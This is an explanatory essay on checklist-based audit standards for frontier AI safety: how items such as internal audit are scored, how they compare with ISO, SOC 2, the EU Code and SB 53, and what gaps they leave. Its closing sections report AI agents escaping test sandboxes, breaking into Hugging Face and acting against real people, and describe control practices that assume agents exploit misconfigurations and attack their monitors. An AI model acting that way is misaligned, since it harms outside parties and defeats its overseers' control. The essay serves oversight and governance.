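# Checklist-based audit standards for frontier AI safety and how they age

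## What a checklist-based audit standard is and how it is used

A checklist-based audit standard is a published, versioned list of items that an assessor uses to judge an AI developer or one of its systems. An item can be a practice (the developer has an internal audit function), a control (only a few named employees can copy the model) or a test result (the model stayed below a set score on questions about biological weapons). The assessor looks for evidence on each item and records a judgment, and the judgments together produce a score, a grade or a certificate. Financial auditors, food inspectors and product testers have long used published standards, but the practice is new for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed an early grading scheme when only four of these companies had published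 the kind of safety policy it addresses.

### The basic terms

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if it is at most a year behind the best available performance across a wide range of capability benchmarks, which are standardized tests of what models can do. An unchanged model can leave this category when better ones appear, so a standard for frontier AI applies to a different set of systems each year, even if nobody edits it.

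Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims, then assures others that the claims are accurate or that the organization meets a standard. Frontier AI auditing is stricter, requiring an independent third party to verify the developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information." Under these definitions, someone who grades a company from its website is carrying out an assessment rather than a frontier AI audit. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside scrutiny of AI companies today relies on such public material.

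The standard is what a company is judged against, and it can come from the company's own policy, a law, or an industry's idea of good practice. A company checked only against its own claims will pass if it claims almost nothing. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, and its result may serve as evidence for a checklist item. Brundage and colleagues also use the word for measurements of the organization. Certification is a formal decision by an outside body that an organization meets a standard's requirements, and it usually comes with a certificate.

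Many checklists for frontier developers assess the safety framework, a developer's published policy for identifying, measuring and limiting severe risks from its models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Alaga and colleagues find four parts in a typical framework. Risk identification describes how the company's systems could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a chemical weapon, and when the risk would become unacceptable. Risk assessment covers the evaluations that would reveal a dangerous capability and the results that count as a warning. Risk mitigation sets out the safeguards for each level of capability, along with any "red lines" at which the company would stop training or deploying a model. Risk governance specifies who ensures that the company follows the framework. There is no universal standard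 of acceptable risk, so each developer sets its own threshold.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research organization SaferAI, uses a similar division and centers it on if-then pairs. If a measurable indicator of risk crosses its threshold (say, a model completes a certain kind of cyberattack in testing), an indicator of control must reach its own threshold (say, the company's filters stop a given share of attack requests). If the controls fall short, the company should pause development or deployment until they improve. The paper found twelve companies with a published framework after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, where companies had promised to write them, and six others that had made the promise but published nothing.

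### One item, from wording to revision

One proposal is that a developer's own internal auditors should check how it manages AI risk. An internal audit unit examines a company's governance, risk management and controls and reports directly to the board, so its findings need not pass through the managers it examines. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that such units are common in listed companies, banks and public bodies. In the Three Lines Model, a common scheme for dividing up risk work, the first line is the managers who make the decisions, the second is the specialists who advise and challenge them, and the third is internal audit. In 2023, when safety frameworks barely existed, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* argued for bringing that third line to AI companies.

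Item 4.3.1 on Stelling and colleagues' list of 65 reads: "The company has an internal audit function involved in AI governance." According to the item's short explanation, the framework should include a body that provides independent assurance and has the power to review risks and controls. The review requirement is harder to meet. A unit that only confirms that staff followed the procedure meets just part of the item.

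Assessors next gather evidence. SaferAI's assessors considered only each company's safety framework, excluding model cards (the reports that accompany a model's release) and research papers. For Microsoft they found one relevant sentence: "This framework is subject to Microsoft's broader corporate governance procedures, including independent internal audit." The same sentence also earned Microsoft 10% on a separate item about board oversight. An auditor with inside access could ask for much more. Brundage and colleagues list organization charts, board minutes, earlier compliance reviews and staff interviews among the sources a company might make available. The most useful document for this item would probably be the audit plan, because it would show whether the controls on frontier models are included. In the process Gomez and colleagues describe, the chief audit executive proposes this plan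 and the board approves it.

Scoring companies against the checklist requires judgment. At SaferAI, one researcher made the first pass over the governance items, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency across companies. They could give 0% (no mention), 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. Microsoft got 50%, the highest mark of the twelve companies, because it promises an independent internal audit but doesn't say whether the auditors look at how well the risk controls work or only at procedural compliance. G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, got 25% for internal audits that verify compliance with its policy. Anthropic also got 25%, for internal reviews without a named audit function. Google DeepMind and xAI got 10%, and the remaining seven, including OpenAI and Meta, got 0%. A strict reader could defend 25% for Microsoft too, because its fourteen-word sentence gives so little detail,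 and Stelling and colleagues concede that the boundary between neighboring marks is not always sharp.

The mark then enters a weighted average. This item makes up half of the audit score, which is a fifth of the risk governance score, which is a quarter of the overall score. The item therefore makes up 2.5% of the overall score, and Microsoft's half mark accounts for 1.25 percentage points of its 18% total.

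How useful a mark is depends on what the assessors publish with it. For each of 780 pairings of company and item, SaferAI published its score, the passages it relied on and its reasoning. It often added advice, such as that Microsoft could clarify whether its internal audit covers AI risk management. The audit report that Brundage and colleagues describe would also state its scope, its assurance level (a grade for how much confidence the findings deserve) and the conditions under which its conclusions hold.

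A score can change because a company rewrites its framework or because the assessor changes its rules. When a company revised its framework during the study, SaferAI re-scored the affected items, but it did not update scores after the assessment closed. Anthropic's marks therefore describe version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, although the company released version 3 in February 2026. SaferAI has also changed its own rules. Its first ratings, in 2024, drew on everything a company had published, while the 2025 ratings drew only on frameworks, so a company's score could change between the two editions even if the company changed nothing.

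### Scorecards, certificates and legal checks

A researcher, a certifier and a regulator can use the same checklist item to answer different questions. The researcher wants a score for comparing companies, the certifier has to decide whether an organization conforms to the standard, and the regulator has to decide whether it has broken a rule.

SaferAI's ratings are a public scorecard, which outsiders compile from published documents without the company's permission. Another, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), gives a score, a short justification and a source for each indicator. Microsoft, for example, gets credit for internal red-teaming, in which a company's own staff attack its systems to find weaknesses, because it has an AI Red Team. According to Stelling and colleagues, regulators can use such results to look for gaps that call for new rules,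 investors to estimate their exposure, firms that build products on a frontier model to see what risks they might inherit, and campaigners as material for their campaigns. The companies themselves may be the most important readers, because Alaga and colleagues expect poor public grades to push them to improve their frameworks. This depends on the companies caring about the grade and seeing the graders as legitimate.

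Certification is a commercial arrangement. A company hires an auditor, opens some of its records, and shows the resulting certificate or report to prospective customers. Security and procurement staff at the company and its customers handle certification day to day. Three general standards already existed when checklists for frontier developers appeared, though one of them does not lead to a certificate.

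The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in 2023, is voluntary guidance for building trustworthiness into the design, development, use and evaluation of AI products. It matters to auditors mainly as a source of checklist items. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes US state legislators using it as a baseline for binding standards while NIST works on an update.

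ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines by which an organization directs its work with AI. The catalogue entry in iTeh's *Information technology* gives its scope as requirements and guidance for establishing, implementing, maintaining and continually improving such a system. The standard leaves the arrangements for certification to others. DQS, a certification body, describes an independent audit in two stages, followed by a certificate and periodic surveillance. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an accreditation body watches certifiers conduct an audit, reviews their methods and the competence of their teams, and repeats the accreditation process every year. The standard also has a counterpart to the internal audit item, since Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* page lists internal audit among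 its requirements. Those internal auditors must examine the management system, which they could do properly without ever asking whether a threshold for dangerous capabilities is set in the right place.

SOC 2 is an attestation, a report in which an auditor gives an opinion on a service provider's general controls, whatever the service. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) governs the rules for these reports. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser notes that audit firms compete for repeat business and that promises of "fast and easy" reports have threatened SOC 2's credibility. He advises buyers of AI agents to find out exactly which product, model version and data flows an audit covered before giving the certificate any weight.

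None of these three documents was written for frontier models. The NIST and ISO documents are for organizations that make or use any kind of AI, and SOC 2 applies whether or not an organization uses AI. Frontier developers display ISO and SOC 2 security certificates on their websites. Gomez and colleagues accept that these certificates strengthen confidence in particular technical claims, but see little evidence that outside assurance yet covers company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks. Such a certificate gives a buyer some evidence that customer data is protected, but almost no evidence about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

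In legal checks, a public authority decides whether to demand changes or impose a penalty. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI with systemic risk, and these providers can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Commitment 8 of the Code is close to SaferAI's internal audit item. It requires a signatory to assign responsibility for providing assurance that its management of systemic risk is adequate, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The Code lets the company decide how to structure and staff that assurance, so a developer's arrangement could score zero on SaferAI's item and still be lawful.

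California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation of it, so the company's own document serves as the checklist. This makes the wording more important. A company that writes "we will commission an audit each year" breaks its commitment if it skips a year, but one that writes "we may consider an audit" would be hard to penalize for not having one. Stelling and colleagues already mark down discretionary phrases for a related reason, though they add that what counts as a violation under the California law remains unclear. Illinois has gone further and requires annual independent audits.

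### Why assessors work from lists

A checklist makes companies comparable. SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks on the same 65 items, so it could calculate that a company adopting the best existing provision on every item would score 54%, compared with a median of 18%. It could not have calculated this from a separate essay on each company.

Lists also make a judgment easier to repeat. If the checklist item is whether a framework mentions an internal audit function, a second reader can check the answer against the quoted sentence in a few minutes. The rubric by Alaga and colleagues requires broader judgments. It has only seven criteria, graded from A to F, with 21 indicators to make them more concrete. One criterion is how likely the framework is to keep risks at an acceptable level if the company follows it. That is arguably the question everyone wants answered, but Alaga and colleagues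 admit that answering it takes judgment calls that few people could credibly make. They suggest surveys of outside researchers, workshops after which graders may change their grades (the Delphi method), or audits with access to confidential information.

Cost also matters. Four researchers scored and reviewed SaferAI's whole set using a little over 100 pages of company documents, without having to negotiate access agreements. An audit that relies on confidential records costs more, and the cost rises with the level of confidence the auditor seeks. Customers also save money because many of them can rely on one shared assessment instead of each investigating the same developer.

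Brundage and colleagues warn that frontier AI auditing could decay into a "checkbox exercise" or lag behind the industry. Checklists are vulnerable to this because there is little agreement on the items, the items leave gaps in coverage, and versions stay in use after the systems they were written for have changed.

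## Where the items come from and how far experts agree on them

Whether a checklist includes an internal audit item depends on where its drafter looks, though the item is equally sensible whatever the source. SaferAI borrowed the item from other industries. A drafter who started from a survey of experts would have found fairly strong support for it. One who collected only what most AI companies already promise would probably have left it out, because internal audit doesn't appear in most of the published frameworks.

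### Rules from aviation, nuclear power and finance

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) set out the scheme behind SaferAI's 65 items in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. They object that AI companies' safety policies generally ignore the literature on risk management, which other dangerous industries have refined for decades. They take probabilistic risk assessment from nuclear power and aviation. In this method, an analyst draws an event tree, which traces the consequences of an initial failure, and a fault tree, which traces an accident back to its possible causes, and then estimates how likely each path is. The framework also follows finance and listed companies in having a board risk committee, an executive in charge of the risk process, and auditors who report to the board.

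The most demanding item that Campos and colleagues borrow is the risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. In US aviation, the regulator requires failures that would prevent continued safe flight to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight for a single plane. Campos and colleagues want AI developers to state a comparable figure, preferably as probability times severity per year, and to derive their if-then pairs from it. The tolerance and the capability that triggers the rule together determine the minimum strength of the safeguards.

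Campos and colleagues give an example, which they label fictional, based on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks for language models. If a model scores 60%, the company must maintain level 3 on a scale of protection against model theft to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. To set a threshold like the 60% score, a developer could ask a panel of experts which task a model would have to complete before a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large company rose by ten percentage points. They concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given safeguard keeps risk below the tolerance.

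The drafters, most of them at SaferAI, would like regulators to set the tolerance through a democratic process. For now, they ask each developer to set and document its own. The drafters themselves chose which practices to carry over from other industries, and three of them also worked on the study that scored the companies.

Borrowing checklist items from other industries favors risks that resemble accidents in a machine with one purpose and a long record of failures. Frontier AI fits this pattern badly, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum points out that, unlike a reactor, a general-purpose model has no defined use. It adds that nuclear engineers can count past component failures, while AI risk estimates rely on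 expert opinion, and that aviation rules mostly guard against unintended failure, while AI frameworks focus more on deliberate misuse.

SaferAI's scores are consistent with this. A company that combined the best existing provisions would score 75% on risk governance but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can follow precedents from other industries, while risk analysis for frontier AI may need practices that are still under development. An internal auditor's job is much the same at a bank and an AI company, but no one has operating data on language models comparable to a billion flight hours.

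### What experts endorsed in 2023

An expert survey also supported many of SaferAI's items. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate their agreement, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), with 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. They used "AGI labs" to mean companies trying to build AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They received 51 responses (55.4%) between 26 April and 8 May 2023.

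The experts supported almost all of the statements, which scored 1.39 on average, and only 4.5% of 2,285 ratings were in disagreement. Risk assessment before deployment and evaluations for dangerous capabilities scored highest, at 1.9, followed at 1.8 by outside audits of models, safety restrictions on their use, and red-teaming by outsiders. Having an internal audit team scored 1.3. Support was weakest for notifying other labs before deploying a powerful model (0.4), not deploying models much more capable than any existing one (0.6), and letting researchers from rival labs examine a model before deployment (0.7).

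Schuett and colleagues drew the statements from current and planned company practice, published proposals and conversations with colleagues. They also chose whom to invite and acknowledge a likely bias toward people they knew. Lab employees, the largest group with 25 people, agreed more (1.54 on average) than respondents from civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16). The paper suggests that people closer to the technology support the practices more strongly. Another possible reason is that some statements described what the labs were already doing. The sample leaned heavily toward specialists in AI safety and governance, and the paper recommends that later surveys add safety engineers and people from aviation and nuclear power.

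This bias runs in the opposite direction to the bias from borrowing. Enterprise risk management, a company-wide process that Campos and colleagues consider standard in most industries, scored only 1.0, and a quarter of respondents answered "I don't know." A similarly worded statement about information security standards scored 1.5. Schuett and colleagues suspect that many respondents had never heard of the risk management frameworks named as examples.

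The experts readily agreed with the practices they were shown, but the median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or roughly fifteen seconds per rating. When asked what was missing, respondents proposed 50 further practices, only two of which came from more than one person.

### Company practice and formal standards

A third method is to read the companies' own policies and list what they share. METR, a research organization that helped introduce the idea of such policies, did this in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found nine elements across twelve companies. All twelve companies include safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a plan for updating the policy. Nine companies set capability thresholds, eight say when they would halt development, and seven commit to testing that does not underestimate what a model can do. When METR published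 its first version in August 2024, it had three detailed policies to compare.

The items come from the companies' own policies, and the reviewer decides when two differently worded passages count as the same element. The list is realistic because at least one company has already agreed to each item, but it favors the status quo because it excludes practices that no company has adopted, even useful ones. A fully quantified risk tolerance, for example, would be left out.

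The method can also become circular. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework for a hypothetical developer, drawing mainly on the EU's Code of Practice and secondarily on *Common Elements*. METR says the sample is not necessarily its idea of a good framework. If a company copies it, the common elements will look more common at the next count.

The number of published frameworks is weak evidence of agreement about their contents, because companies had promised at the Seoul summit to publish such documents. The Frontier Model Forum nonetheless treats twelve of them as a sign of "growing industry consensus on responsible development practices." Its *Risk Taxonomy* also reports emerging consensus on three areas: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behavior. All Forum members cover at least two of the three. Meta's framework, for instance, covers cybersecurity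 and chemical and biological risks, but not autonomy.

Formal standards bodies have stricter rules about agreement. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), national standards bodies nominate the experts who draft a text, and those bodies then vote on it. Consensus means that no important interest keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue, which does not require unanimity. Determined objectors can still delay or weaken a text. The process probably favors organizations that can afford to send staff to meetings for years, and wording that lets each of them do things its own way.

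Turning practices into standards also takes time. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the main AI standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, were largely written before general-purpose systems emerged and primarily address narrow ones. Schuett and colleagues describe a sequence in which companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies adopt them and legislators write them into law, though in practice the steps overlap. A standards body that waits for best practices to emerge will be working on practices that companies tried out some time ago.

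### When a broad statement becomes a threshold

Schuett and colleagues think their abstract wording raised agreement. They did not say how or when a lab should carry out each practice, so one respondent may have had next year in mind and another the period just before AGI. Some of their results fit this view. "Appropriate safety restrictions" after deployment scored 1.8, while releasing a model in stages scored 1.3 and offering it only through a controlled interface scored 1.2. Schuett and colleagues instead explain these lower scores by saying that the statements were still too general, because the right way to deploy depends on the case. The experts did not rate both a broad and a precise version of the same item, so we cannot tell from the survey which explanation is right.

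A later survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), asked experts how effective particular measures would be in four areas of risk. Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information had strong support in all four, while opinion on some other measures varied with the risk. For some risks, such as disruption of critical sectors, more than half the experts backed most of the measures. Experts can evidently agree on somewhat more detailed items, although a named measure is still much less specific than a numerical threshold that a model or safeguard must meet.

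Biological weapons are the best place to look for agreement on a threshold, because nearly every framework covers them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports an emerging industry consensus on one core threshold, based on discussions among member firms and the wider biosafety community. The companies' policies, as METR and the Forum quoted them in 2025, describe the same general risk, that a model could help non-experts make a weapon, but differ on nearly everything an assessor would need to measure.

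| Company | Who receives the help | How much help counts | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Enough to "significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | The situation in 2023 |
| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" assistance in creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
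| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Microsoft | A medium-skilled person for a known threat, or an expert for a new one | "Meaningful uplift" | Tools and information available now, including models anyone can download |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Enough to carry out complex laboratory work consistently | Existing tools, including other frontier models |

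None of the five thresholds contains a test score. Two assessors could read "meaningful" differently, and even if they agreed, their answer could change with the entry in the last column. A model that gives novices as much help as a rival product already on sale could cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Meta's. METR notes that xAI and Magic put much more weight on benchmark scores than most other companies do.

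The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* recommends that developers say how often they will reassess risk, for example at every twofold, fourfold or sixfold increase in capability "on relevant dimensions." Everyone can support this recommendation because it lets each company choose the multiple and the dimensions.

### Three unsettled questions

Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems of frontier AI risk management by type: those where experts lack a scientific or technical consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where the principles are settled but companies apply them badly. The paper has 29 authors, who caution that being listed does not necessarily mean endorsing all of it. Three of the open problems directly affect what a checklist can require.

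The first is how to set a risk tolerance, which Ziosi and colleagues class as a conflict with established practice. Britain's nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. These show that harm is possible but give little indication of how likely it is, which also depends on who is trying to cause harm and what defenses they face. Campos and colleagues argue that without an explicit tolerance, risk can keep rising as capabilities grow, and no one can identify when it became too high. But a figure for AI would be based on little accident data, so "1% a year" may be only a panel's guess, even if it looks like an engineering limit. All twelve companies score below 25% on defining a tolerance, and Stelling and colleagues find that many thresholds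 use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

Developers also disagree about the baseline for measuring added risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice using the tools of 2021 has a 1% chance of making a weapon, and that a standard forbids any model that adds three percentage points or more. Five models are then released in turn, each adding two points. If the baseline is the previous model, all five pass, and the novice's chance reaches 11%. The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual increase "risk creep." If the baseline is the tools of 2021, the second model fails. But the Forum says a fixed baseline could also hold back a careful developer while less careful ones release similar models anyway.

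Company policies set their own safeguards but make allowances for competitors. OpenAI's lets it relax its safeguards if a rival has released a comparable system without similar protection, provided that it confirms this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic's 2025 policy measured initial risk against a 2023 baseline but allowed it to reconsider its safeguards if a competitor moved ahead without equivalent ones. Ziosi and colleagues treat the baseline problem as poor application of settled principles. This principle seems unsettled, since the Forum itself describes the choice of baseline as an open question.

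The clearest gap in the science is how well safeguards work, which Ziosi and colleagues label a lack of consensus. Engineers in older industries know the limits of their controls from long experience operating them. Many controls for frontier AI are recent, and some have no sustained record of real-world use. This is a problem for any item that names a required level of protection, because the drafter has to say how much protection a filter or security measure provides.

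### Waiting for agreement or writing the item anyway

If the drafters of a standard wait for experts to agree on an item, they will publish late or settle for wording vague enough for everyone to accept. They can be precise if they go ahead without agreement, but the item will then reflect their own views.

There are good reasons to wait. How much risk society should accept is partly a question of values, and neither a research group nor a company has a mandate to answer it. Campos and colleagues assign the decision to regulators, and the Frontier Model Forum calls for inclusive public debate. Premature items can also do harm. Ziosi and colleagues warn that uncoordinated initiatives may rest on flawed assumptions about the state of the field and confuse people about which rules apply where. Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised agreement with their statements, but they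 call this high agreement "a feature, not a bug," because later work can make widely supported practices concrete.

But when a checklist lacks an item, developers still decide the question themselves. A developer that judges its safeguards good enough to release a model has accepted some level of risk, and Campos and colleagues point out that outsiders usually cannot tell what that level is. Companies also have a reason not to agree to a precise item that they would have to meet. Even when experts agree on a general practice, the details can be slow to follow. Experts gave risk assessment almost unanimous support in 2023, yet the frameworks SaferAI scored still left the acceptable level of risk largely undefined.

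The argument for going ahead is that people can test and correct a precise item. A critic who thinks 60% on Cybench is the wrong trigger can say why and propose another, whereas the word "severe" gives the critic little that is specific to dispute. Publishing the reasoning behind an item makes it easier to criticize, and a body that meets regularly to revise the standard could act on the criticism.

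One objection to checklists is that their drafters' preferences can decide the result. Across the twelve companies METR covers, its nine elements are present in 89 of 108 cases, or 82%, while SaferAI's median score is 18%. The two figures don't contradict each other, because METR records only whether an element is present, without grading it. Still, a company could cite the 82% as proof of a mature industry, and a critic the 18% as proof of negligence.

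Drafters can largely avoid the dilemma for organizational items, because they can write them precisely without relying on unsettled science. Experts supported internal audit in 2023, other industries have long experience with it, and an assessor can check whether the auditors report to the board. SaferAI's item, including its review requirement, is reasonable to require now.

For risk thresholds, the most workable compromise is to require developers to state their tolerance as a probability and a severity, choose a baseline and defend both, without dictating what they choose. California's SB 53 is looser and asks large developers to describe how they define and assess their thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice goes somewhat further and requires measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Such items make companies easier to compare and give regulators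 something to dispute. They do not settle how much risk is too much, so a company could in principle satisfy them by stating a tolerance of one catastrophe per decade. SaferAI's method has the same limit because it assesses the presence of commitments rather than their quality.

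## What the lists leave out

Even when experts agree on every item in a standard, the standard may not cover the harm that eventually occurs. A coverage gap is a risk, type of system or stage of development that no item addresses. These gaps are harder to notice than badly worded items because an assessor working through a list has little reason to think about what isn't on it.

### Finding a gap with a crosswalk

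A crosswalk is a table that matches items in one standard to items in another. A company can use it to save work, because evidence collected for one certificate may also satisfy an item in another standard. An assessor can use one to look for gaps by listing risks and stages of development in the rows and standards in the columns, then searching each standard for text that addresses each row. An empty cell means that the standard doesn't address that risk or stage, and if the whole row is empty, none of the standards do.

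Deciding what fills a cell is the hard part. ISO 31000, a standard for managing risk in any organization, calls for a process to identify risks. Read generously, this covers everything from fraud to an AI agent that escapes its operators, so the standard's column would have no empty cells. A stricter rule counts an item only if an assessor could mark a developer down for ignoring the specific risk in that row.

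The table below applies the stricter rule to ISO 31000, California's SB 53 and *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The last of these, from three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency), lists ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents go beyond their instructions. "Super intelligence" here means AI. According to ExecutiveGov, a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use the term.

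| | ISO 31000 | California's SB 53 | NIST, NSA and CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | General duty only | Specific: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Mostly excluded: actions that an attacker prompts count as "instructed" |
| Loss of control | General duty only | Specific: a model evading the control of its developer or user | Specific: the document's main subject |
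| Internal use | General duty only | Specific: assessing and reporting catastrophic risk from internal use | Partial: incidents during use count, but the practices are mainly for training and evaluation |
| Training and testing | General duty only | Partial: development counts, but only for catastrophic harm | Specific: the document's main setting |

The ISO column is uniform because risk management standards set out procedures for finding risks and do not list the risks themselves, as *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) explains. An assessor can ask whether the developer has such a procedure, but cannot cite a line in the standard about testing.

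SB 53 has the best coverage of the three, although two of its cells are weaker than they look. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development as well as its deployment, but only for incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A break-in at another company could fall well below those thresholds. The duty for internal use is clear, but outsiders cannot tell who is responsible for carrying it out. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI, who looked at public disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found no named person or team in charge of assessing catastrophic risk from internal use or filing the quarterly reports. Someone may well do both jobs without being publicly named.

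The rows also overlap. An agent that escapes during a test belongs under both "loss of control" and "training and testing." Because SB 53 has a specific entry for loss of control, a hasty reader might assume it fully covers loss of control during a test. A more careful crosswalk would give each combination of risk and stage its own row. Two risks across three stages (training and testing, internal use, and release) would take six rows, and readers could easily see where SB 53's coverage is weak.

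### Company frameworks compared with international standards

The memo by Ziosi and colleagues, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in October 2025, is the fullest comparison of this kind. It compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with ISO 31000, its AI counterpart ISO/IEC 23894, and safety standards from fields such as medical devices. It covers six parts of risk management, from assigning responsibility to choosing safeguards.

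The company frameworks are more concrete than the standards because they name specific dangers and capability thresholds. They also include measures that AI risk standards rarely mention, such as filters against misuse and releasing a model in stages. Some provide channels for reporting serious incidents, which neither ISO 31000 nor ISO/IEC 23894 explicitly addresses. OpenAI's framework includes testing by independent outsiders, which is also rare in the standards.

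The frameworks are much weaker at finding risks that the company has not already listed. Under ISO 31000, an organization should consider where a risk could come from, what events could follow, who could suffer, and how reliable its information is. Many of the frameworks start from a fixed set of risks instead, even where they call their process "holistic." OpenAI considers a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. These criteria keep the framework focused, but the measurability requirement can exclude a risk simply because nobody has built a test for it.

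Capability thresholds also give little indication of how likely harm is, and Ziosi and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the same level means the same risk in different areas. Under the international standards, the analysis should end in an estimate of likelihood or severity, and the organization should justify its criteria. But the standards are abstract. ISO 31000 prescribes no technique for analyzing risk, so a developer could follow its process without running any of the capability tests that the company frameworks rely on.

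The memo recommends combining the two. A future standard would keep the companies' thresholds and triggers but require developers to justify each threshold and link it to severity and likelihood. It would add a process for finding new risks, with a defined role for outside experts. Developers would evaluate risk both before and after applying safeguards, which separates the choice of safeguards from the decision to release. They would also commit in advance to the possible outcomes, such as proceeding, strengthening the safeguards, withholding the model or stopping its development.

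These are sensible recommendations, and an assessor could check most of them from documents. But the comparison covers only published frameworks, and Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge several times that a company may do more internally. Their six headings also follow the steps of risk management rather than the stages of a model's development. They note that a company's internal use of its models can create severe risks, but they discuss testing as a way to measure risk, not as an activity that can cause harm. A comparison can reveal gaps only in the areas it includes, and nine months later a serious incident occurred in an area this comparison had left out.

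### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No customer or malicious user was involved. Other developers soon admitted to similar incidents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 disclosed cases from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. The same author's own tally is above 80, though that depends on what counts as a separate incident.

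The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how AISI's agents took sustained action against real people during a cybersecurity evaluation. Since the same gap affected a specialist public tester as well as several companies, it is unlikely to be one firm's oversight.

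The general danger was already familiar. In 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* listed loss of control, along with misuse and societal harm, as a risk for that year's AI Safety Summit. In March 2026, four months before the break-in, AISI introduced a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox, the isolated computing environment in which developers test them.

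The lists were slower to treat escape as a hazard of testing itself. Under a typical safety framework, a company adds safeguards in response to test results, which is too late if an agent does damage during the test. Security items focused mostly on threats to the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices, for instance, presents security as protecting models from theft, loss, misuse and exploitation. Protecting everyone else from the model is a different task, although some of the same controls help with both.

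General cybersecurity lists came closest to having a relevant item. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 had controls for limiting access and protecting networks, which a developer could have applied to a test environment as to its other systems. ISO 31000 contained only its general duty, and SB 53 covered development only where the potential harm was catastrophic. Neither would have given an assessor in June 2026 a specific prompt to check whether agents under test could attack a stranger's computer.

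### Items written after the incident

The US practices of 16 October, from NIST, NSA and CISA, fill that cell by defining a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits set by their operator. In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, a system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. The definition covers incidents during development, evaluation and use, whether or not they harm an outsider. A near miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

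Some of the practices would look strange on an older checklist. Developers should design their controls assuming that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities." According to the National Law Review's summary, they should also treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the software that monitors it, and after an incident they should have humans verify the key facts, with cross-checks by models from a different family. Before restarting, they should verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did.

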